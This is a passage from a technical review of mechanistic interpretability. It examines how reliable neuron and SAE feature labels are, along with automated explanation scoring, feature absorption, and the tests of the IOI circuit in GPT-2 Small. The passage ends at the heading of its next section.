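Donnelly and Roegiest's other test raises a doubt about what "sentiment" means. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every single-sentence review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 92% to 52%. One extra word barely affected the full-length reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50%. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole text stayed accurate, so the neurons' final values depend heavily on the last few words. Donnelly and Roegiest didn't report this test for the sentiment neuron alone, but Radford and colleagues had described that neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is a narrower label than "whether the review is favourable".

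### One neuron with three meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher searched. The language model BERT represents a sentence in its final layer as 768 numbers, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date and described an event, and in novels, to sentences about someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

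To see how common this was, the team collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people examined each set without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

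The random directions show that a theme among a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose that most of these themes come from how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences sit close together, so the farthest points in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Similarly, people in the northernmost villages of Italy mostly speak German, and many in those of Finland speak Sámi, but latitude doesn't measure the use of either language. Their measure of this clustering was low throughout, though significantly higher for directions with a pattern than for those without (0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1). Annotators probably also imagined some of the patterns, since some found them far more readily than others.

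Some neurons do have a consistent relationship to language across datasets, but their top ten sentences are a poor place to look for it. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For about 2% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The words most often involved included "can", "is" and "was".

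### Predicting responses from pictures

An experiment on an image network gave a more favourable result. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether examples help people predict what a unit in InceptionV1 will respond to, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied images that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time after studying feature visualizations and 92% after studying photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

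The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second, with 23, gave the same result. The second experiment is also relevant to the cherry-picking critique, because units hand-picked for interpretability were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

But Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible, so they took the new photographs from the extremes too. Participants had to tell an input that activates the unit most from one that activates it least. For the legal-text neuron, that would mean choosing between a contract and a passage that doesn't activate the neuron. The label would get nearly every such question right despite its 20% recall, because the questions would never include the recipes and hymns that activate the neuron at half strength. The experiment shows that examples can help people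 predict a unit's responses, but it doesn't measure how far down the range of activations they remain useful.

### Simulating a neuron from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the test. Working at OpenAI, they showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, and asked for a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 saw only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

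score = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*aᵢ* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² · Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)²]

Here *aᵢ* is the real activation on token *i*, *sᵢ* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and useless ones score about 0.

The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons weren't very interesting. The average score in one layer was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). A correlation of 0.147 corresponds to about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and one of 0.8 to 64%.

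Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside the network and measures how much the output changes. An explanation scores 1 if the output doesn't change, and 0 if it changes as much as it would if the activations were replaced by their average. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, this test takes so much computation that Bills's team mostly relied on the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

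The choice of passages matters as much as the formula. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages may contain no activations to predict. Researchers usually address this by mixing five top-activating passages with five random ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the scores less noisy but biases them towards strong activations.

The legal-text neuron shows how large the bias can be. If we simplify by giving each passage a single activation, the label is wrong about 16,000 non-legal passages where the neuron fires and 1,000 legal ones where it doesn't, which together make up 1.7% of the million. The chance that five random passages include none of these errors is 0.983⁵, or about 92%. The label also gets the five top passages right, because they are all legal. It will therefore usually get all ten right and score close to 1, although it covers only a fifth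 of the neuron's firings.

### Errors in the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether high-scoring labels had this problem. Christopher Potts, a co-author, later wrote a defence of the field. The team drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They tested each neuron on sentences containing words that fitted its label, and searched a large body of text for other words that made it fire.

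The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

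Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. The recall figure is open to fair objection on this point, because weak activations may be noise and OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 means the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. But the low threshold makes the precision figure more damaging, because even the faintest activation would have counted as a success, and on average 36% of the fitting words produced none.

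Some of the errors come from loose wording, which makes a label harder to refute and harder to use. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Other explanations name a general category and then narrow it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so a reader can't tell whether to include question marks.

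Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identify neurons that the network uses. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is", copied in the activations of selected neurons from a run with a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels changed the answer about as often as the same number of neurons selected at random. The labels did somewhat better on tasks involving numbers.

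Neurons selected by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so influential neurons existed but the labels were a poor way to identify them. However, the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, and in the first layer it took hundreds. Part of the failure may therefore come from treating single neurons as the units to explain.

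### Scoring the features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since applied the same methods to SAE features, whose labels score higher than those for neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that features are much easier to interpret than neurons, even after an adjustment that keeps only the most active neurons on each token. This is progress, but similar scores did not distinguish trained language models from random ones in experiments by Heap and colleagues.

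The scores also depend on details that readers rarely see. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early comparison, used five top passages and five random ones, but left out random passages on which the feature's activation didn't vary. This helps expose labels that miss some of a feature's uses, because the feature is active in every random passage that remains. But it also removes the passages where the feature is inactive, and only those can show that a label predicts activation where there is none. In July 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concluded that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

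EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that simulation can also give high scores to explanations that are too broad. If a feature fires on "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator could mark the word wherever it appears and still achieve a high correlation. In the group's alternative, detection, a language model is given whole passages and must identify which contain the feature. The test uses activating passages from every tenth of the feature's range, including weak activations, and twenty random passages where the feature does not fire.

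Detection would quickly expose the legal-text label's poor recall. It would also expose a label as broad as "formal writing", because many of the twenty passages where the neuron is silent would fit it. Detection could still miss a smaller gap. Only 1,000 of the 980,000 passages where the neuron is silent are legal, so a random sample of twenty has about a 2% chance of including even one legal passage. To find such gaps, a researcher has to look for inputs that fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

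*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that, in image networks too, checking a description against the images that activate a neuron most tests a very small portion of its activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) computes the correlation between a neuron's activations and its label over a whole test set of 10,000 images. This becomes expensive when people, rather than a program, have to decide whether an image fits the label. In *Beyond Top Activations*, using 180 images and three raters for each neuron cost about $2.20 per neuron, and the estimated correlation still had an expected error of 20–25%. At that price, checking one label for each of a million features would cost about $2.2 million.

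### Feature absorption

SAEs also have a fault of their own, in which a feature with an otherwise good label does not fire on some inputs that fit the label. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption in a 2024 study of features for the first letter of a word. A feature may fire on so many words beginning with S that "starts with S" seems obviously right, yet not fire on "short" because a more specific feature for that word fires instead.

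The training objective encourages this. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, and an L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths, charges it 2. It could instead learn a single direction that combines them:

*d* = (*d*ₛ + *d*_short) / √2

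One feature at strength √2 then reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE's loss is lower when the general feature is off, even though the model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S.

Researchers cannot detect absorption from top-activating examples or from a random sample of the feature's firings. Recall, in the sense used here, may be perfect while precision falls. (Someone who treats the feature as a detector of S-words would swap the terms and say the feature has low recall.) A researcher can amend the label to "starts with S, except 'short'", but the amendment is another repair after the fact unless she can predict the next exception.

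First letters are convenient for finding such gaps because anyone can check the right answer. For a label such as "legal text", someone first has to decide which passages count. Barez and colleagues list absorption among the main failure modes of SAEs, along with features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

### Labels as working summaries

Few people who produce these labels claim they are exact. OpenAI called its explanations imperfect and warned that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. Defenders can reply that a label is a working summary, which can be useful even if a few inputs don't fit it.

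This is a good reply when the label is a starting point. Suppose someone searches 300,000 labels for "legal" and gets 50 candidates, of which 30 are right. Without the labels she would have had too much to read, but she can test 50 candidates in an afternoon. The 20 mistakes do little harm because she tests every candidate. Huang and colleagues agree that the explanations they criticized can help people explore hypotheses. Intervening on a feature can also work without a perfect description of it. Lee and colleagues cite a project called Sieve, in which changing features for regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text) improved a model's results on coding problems where those expressions mattered.

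The reply is much weaker when someone draws a conclusion from the label without testing it. Which kind of error matters then depends on how the label is used. Someone reading an attribution graph may see that a feature was active and infer that the model was processing legal text. That inference is safe only if recall is high, and with the neuron in the example it would be wrong four times out of five. Someone using a feature as an alarm assumes that the input contains nothing legal when the feature is inactive, which is safe only if precision is high. Absorption is especially bad for alarms, since the feature can fail to activate on a familiar case while working well on all the others.

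### What would vindicate a label

A percentage means little until one knows which inputs it describes. Suppose a neuron meets the standard for a "legal text" label if it fires on at least 90% of legal passages and on fewer than 5% of others. In a million passages of which 5,000 are legal, a neuron that fires on 90% of the legal passages and 4% of the rest meets this standard. But it fires on 4,500 legal passages and 39,800 others, so the label covers only about 10% of its firings.

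To test an unqualified label such as "fires on legal text", a researcher should therefore use two separate samples. The first is a random sample of the neuron's firings above a threshold fixed in advance. The second is a set of legal passages collected without consulting the neuron. These passages should come from at least two sources not used to write the label, and should include unusual cases such as informal messages about a custody hearing. People who can't see the activations should decide which passages count as legal. If 95 of 100 sampled firings are on legal text, and the neuron fires on 95 of 100 legal passages, precision and recall are both probably above 89%, which would justify using the label without rechecking it each time. The label should also predict new activations better than a rival such as "formal language", and better than a table of the neuron's average activation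 on each word, a baseline that Bills and colleagues used.

A label that predicts new inputs imperfectly can still be worth publishing if its precision and recall are reported or its claim is narrowed. "Fires above half its maximum only on legal text" might be true of the neuron in the example, and readers would then know to ignore its weaker activations. A qualified label also suits the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because their strong responses reliably indicated curves while much of their weaker activity remained in dispute. Claiming that the network uses the neuron to process legal text also requires an intervention.

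## Whether circuit explanations survive tests designed to break them

A researcher who describes a circuit claims more than one who labels a neuron, because she has to be right about what each part does and how the parts affect one another, and she has to have found all the important parts. The circuit other researchers have tested most is the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads.

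*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) seeks to explain how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Dahiya and Blondin later traced this behaviour through training. Wang's team made thousands of such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

A model's logits are the raw scores it gives each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. The logit difference used to score the model is the logit for the right name, "Mary", minus the logit for the wrong one, "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

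One simple way to do the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 Small does roughly this with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and signal that the name has already appeared.
- Induction heads send much the same signal by another route.
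- Previous token heads supply the induction heads with information about which word came before which.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the next group's attention away from John.
- Three name mover heads attend mostly to Mary and copy the name they attend to into the output.
- Two negative name mover heads do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes.
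- Eight backup name mover heads don't normally copy the name, but take over if someone ablates the regular name movers.

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's influence only along chosen connections. It then tested most of the proposed roles separately. For example, it calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

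### The team's own tests

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These averages preserve the information that a name should come next but remove the information about which name appears twice. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was (3.56 − 0.46)/3.56, or 87%.

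A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism and uses both. Either copy alone would reproduce the network's behaviour, so a researcher who had found only one would get a perfect score. The team therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M* and comparing what was left:

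incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

Here *F* is the average logit difference. If *K* is the copy that the researcher found, her circuit's *F* drops to zero while the full model still works using the other copy, so the gap is large.

For the IOI circuit, the gap was small when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole group at a time. But an algorithm that searched for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team couldn't say what the sets had in common.

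The third test was minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the team found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the score by at least 1% of the original.

Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Judging the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the worse one. The team reported these results themselves and said that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

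### What the 87% depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the 87% also depends on how the team removed the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, and kept each one only at the word positions where the circuit was supposed to use it, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored "Mary" over "John" by a wider margin than the full model did. The score tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or when they ignored word positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favored "John".

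The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 150%)/2, or 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

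The average also hides large differences between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model had hardly any preference, so the calculation divided by a number near zero. A circuit can have a good average while being too strong on some sentences and too weak on others.

Miller and colleagues think some choices about how to ablate a model have right answers. For instance, a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. Other choices change what the test measures. When the task is to choose between names, setting activations outside the circuit to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that information itself to pass. Replacing those activations with averages keeps that information,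 so it tests only how the model chooses between the names.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference between zeroing a connection and replacing its value with one from another input, using a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing it breaks the network, but replacing its value changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the whole circuit. Those methods left it out because they tested connections by replacement. When Miller and colleagues also used replacement to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

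The 87% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the mechanism Wang and colleagues explained. This criticism applies less to the claims about what individual heads do, because separate experiments tested those claims.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

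- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the inputs. The team allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit should matter as little as a connection added at random.

The tests covered two circuits in Tracr models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The Tracr circuits behaved as ideal circuits should, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The four circuits from trained models were for IOI, induction, "docstring" (naming the next variable in the documentation of a Python function) and "greater-than" (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73).

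| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Docstring | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Failing the equivalence test is less serious than it sounds, because even a circuit that recovered 99% of the model's score on every sentence would fail, since it would always score below the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test isn't conclusive either. It means only that Shi and colleagues found no significant violation, and they didn't measure how often their tests would miss one. The two circuits that did best also came from very small transformers.

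The IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, which examined the connections between heads. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because they tested the heads themselves. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

In easier tests, Shi and colleagues compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of the model. These results contradict the cherry-picking critique's prediction that the IOI circuit is an arbitrary subnetwork that happened to score well.

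### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

The strict tests don't show which sentences a circuit fails on, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for ordinary inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. For each task, they tested a million pairs of sentences. They ran the circuit on the first sentence in each pair and replaced activations outside the circuit with those from the second.

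They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to every possible next word, and is zero if these are identical. If the full model were certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean 0.6%.

When the two sentences in a pair differed only in their names, as in the usual test, the IOI circuit's output diverged from the full model's by 0.59 on average. The divergence was below 2.49 for 99% of pairs but reached 8.83 in the worst case. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob enjoy themselves at a house, and the next sentence begins "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model ranked "Stephen" higher, but the circuit ranked "Jacob" higher. In all ten of the worst cases that the paper prints, the circuit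 chose the repeated name, an error the mechanism is supposed to prevent.

When the second sentence could also have a different place and object, the average divergence rose to 5.15. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by pointing out that the published explanation doesn't depend on places or objects. Their argument is fair, but the divergence also includes differences that the explanation doesn't cover. In eight of the ten worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them", and in the other two it was the right name. Wang and colleagues were explaining how the model chooses between two names, and these results provide little evidence about that choice.

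Kisses and necklaces were especially common among the failures. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but activate when a sentence mentions something romantic. The full sample partly supports this. Sentences with those two objects did badly overall, but so did sentences with some other objects, and several of the worst cases involved basketballs. The researchers formed this idea after looking at the failures, so it needs a test on new objects, just as a label does.

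The greater-than circuit did much better. With closely matched pairs, its average divergence was 0.08 and its worst was 0.60, and even in the worst cases its most likely answers were valid years. Yet it had failed all three of the strict tests, partly because half its connections were unnecessary.

### Causal scrubbing

All these tests check whether a circuit contains enough of the model. A circuit could pass them even if the researcher misdescribed what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the description too.

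The researcher first writes down what information each part of the model carries. She then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that, according to her description, carries the same information. If she has described a part as irrelevant, she can use its activation on any input. If her description is correct, none of these replacements should harm the model's performance.

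If a researcher claims that the duplicate token heads convey only the position of the first "John", not the name, she can test this by replacing their activations with those from "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul threw a ball to", where the repeated name is in the same position. If she is right, the model should still answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the duplicate token and induction heads together. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the position had at least 88%. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because a wrong account of what the heads transmit would probably have failed the test.

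In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the researchers score a description by the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_model) × 100%

*L*_model is the original model's loss, *L*_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and *L*_random is its loss after shuffling its outputs among the inputs. If these losses are 0.5, 1.3 and 4.5, the description recovers (4.5 − 1.3)/(4.5 − 0.5), or 80%.

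The percentage of loss recovered can make an explanation look better than it is. Redwood Research used the method on a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets balances. One explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. A program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance that they balanced, the true proportion, would have had a loss of only 0.573. The percentage was high because the network was very confident, so shuffling its outputs made them badly wrong and produced a very high baseline loss that was easy to improve on.

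A wrong description can also recover all the loss if its errors cancel. Suppose the original model has losses of 1 and 3 on two inputs, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1. The average is still 2, so the description scores 100% even though it is wrong about both. Checking each input separately would expose this. The full method also treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical for circuits in language models.

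### A successful patch through the wrong pathway

Researchers often patch a direction in a layer's activations, rather than a whole head or neuron, to show that the direction represents some feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use the direction that way.

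Imagine a network with three neurons that outputs whatever number *x* it receives. The first neuron equals *x*, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is always 0, though the output would respond to it if it changed. The third equals *x* and does all the work:

output = 2*n*₂ + *n*₃

For *x* = 1, the neurons' activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For *x* = −1, they are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. Suppose a researcher believes that *x* is represented by the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons equally. She patches that direction from the second run into the first. The activations become (0, −1, 1), so the output is −2 + 1 = −1, as she predicted.

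But neither neuron in her direction carries *x* to the output. The first neuron differs between the two runs, so the direction looks informative. The patch converts that difference into a value of −1 for the second neuron, a value it never takes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway.

Patching the first two neurons one at a time would reveal the problem, because neither patch changes the output. Makelov and colleagues think researchers can still patch directions, but need additional evidence before claiming that the network uses the direction they patched. The IOI study mostly replaced the outputs of whole heads, so it is less vulnerable to this illusion than studies of features, which are directions.

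### Several explanations of the same network

Even a careful set of tests may not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable if no amount of data can determine its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers trying to explain one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found 25 interpretations that matched the activations exactly.

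The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while the other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They looked for places in the network where interventions had the effects expected under each algorithm, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

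Interventions on the network's intermediate steps supported two different algorithms equally well, which complicates Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that an explanation should match those steps.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and a richer task would rule out more explanations. But a larger network also has many more candidate explanations, too many to search completely. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop insisting on a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses would need stricter criteria.

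### Why circuits differ from one run to the next

In a language model, researchers can at least check whether a search finds the same circuit twice. The same group did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), first posted in October 2025. They studied three tasks, including IOI, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They searched for a circuit in each of 100 resampled datasets. They also reworded prompts and changed settings, such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

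The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 43%. The circuits varied greatly under nearly every kind of change, partly because the effect of a single connection differs a lot between inputs. The researchers confirmed this variation between inputs for IOI in GPT-2 Small by calculating the effects exactly instead of using the usual fast approximations.

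Choosing a cut-off makes the instability worse. Suppose a connection's average effect is 0.10, its standard deviation across prompts is 0.5, and each dataset has 100 prompts. The estimated average has a standard error of 0.05. If the cut-off is 0.08, the connection will appear in about two circuits out of three, even though the model hasn't changed. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to resample their data routinely and report how stable their circuits are.

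They reran automatic searches, not the manual work behind the IOI circuit. Connections with large effects should also be less likely to appear in some runs but not others. Some of the variation may be systematic, too. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual IOI prompts fell into recurring families.

Different circuits needn't mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), using a task in which a model has to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They ran three searches under each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

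Although the circuits' connections seemed specialized for common or rare words, those found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common-word and rare-word inputs left the computation intact. The researchers compare the extra connections to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels because they are by-products of the search, not adaptations to a particular kind of word.

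A negative result like this tells us little if the tests can't detect a real difference, so the team trained small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue. Ablations showed that six of them used different components for each rule, and the same tests detected this difference. In the main experiment, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy. They also couldn't detect specialization at particular word positions or in features within a component.

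The way researchers ran the circuits also affected these results. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just the connections the search selected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected connections and keeping those found in most runs when the search is repeated.

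Their result makes the instability less worrying, at least for this copying task, because a researcher who finds a different circuit each time may still be finding the same mechanism. It doesn't resolve the XOR problem, where the rival explanations were different algorithms, not just different sets of connections.

### Circuits traced through a substitute network

The features in an attribution graph usually belong to a substitute for part of the model, such as an SAE or a transcoder, which is a similar network trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's layers. A circuit traced through these substitutes describes the model only to the extent that they behave like the parts they replace.

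Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) tested whether a layer's 20 most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing a single word with the most disruptive synonym left about eight or nine of a sparse autoencoder's top 20 features in place, and about 16 of a transcoder's. After a language model reworded the whole sentence, only about two of the sparse autoencoder's 20 remained.

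These figures don't prove that the substitutes were at fault. GPT-2 changed its own prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements, so a faithful substitute should sometimes change its prediction too.

The paper's result is narrower and more constructive than its title, which suggests a proof that interpretability is hopeless. For a given sentence and layer, Ladner and Althoff define a region that contains the activations for many rewordings. They then prove that the substitute and the original differ by at most δ anywhere in this region. Such a proof can only give an upper limit on the error. To show that the error can be large, they searched for rewordings that produced large errors, and found that the errors grew in later layers.

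Training a GPT-2 SAE with this test in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording. The method also works on one layer at a time, so it doesn't yet cover a whole model. These results don't apply to the IOI circuit, because its parts are GPT-2 Small's own attention heads rather than SAE features.

### Whether the IOI account is false or incomplete

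An explanation is false if the network doesn't work as described, and true but partial if the network does work that way but also relies on something the explanation leaves out. Interventions on the described parts should not have the predicted effects if the explanation is false. If it is partial, they should have those effects, but the described parts alone won't reproduce the network's behaviour.

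By this standard, the evidence suggests that the explanation of IOI is true but partial. The name movers copy names, and the position signal has the predicted effect. Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict that if the model relies on detecting which name appears twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

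This prediction supports the general method more than it supports the list of heads, since someone who had never looked inside the model might have guessed that a second "Mary" would cause trouble. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account didn't cover.

The omissions are substantial. The circuit contains only attention heads, but half of GPT-2 Small's layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word position separately. Removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues left their role to future work. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. For lack of time, they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, so the roles of those heads are less certain than that of the name movers.

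The parts missing from a circuit explanation may be hard to describe briefly. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports an automatic search for IOI circuits in fine-tuned models with 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 connections. In the model with standard fine-tuning, faithfulness levelled off after 85–90%, and approaching 100% required a much larger circuit. If the original GPT-2 Small is similar, the rest of its behaviour may depend on many small contributions rather than one more group of heads that a researcher could name.

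The evidence supports saying that several of the 26 heads in the circuit detect the repeated name and steer GPT-2 Small towards the other one, on sentences built from these templates. Saying that the model solves IOI with these 26 heads is too strong. The circuit also can't be relied on to predict the model's answer to a particular sentence, since it sometimes chooses "Jacob" when the model chooses "Stephen".

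## How much of a model the published examples cover

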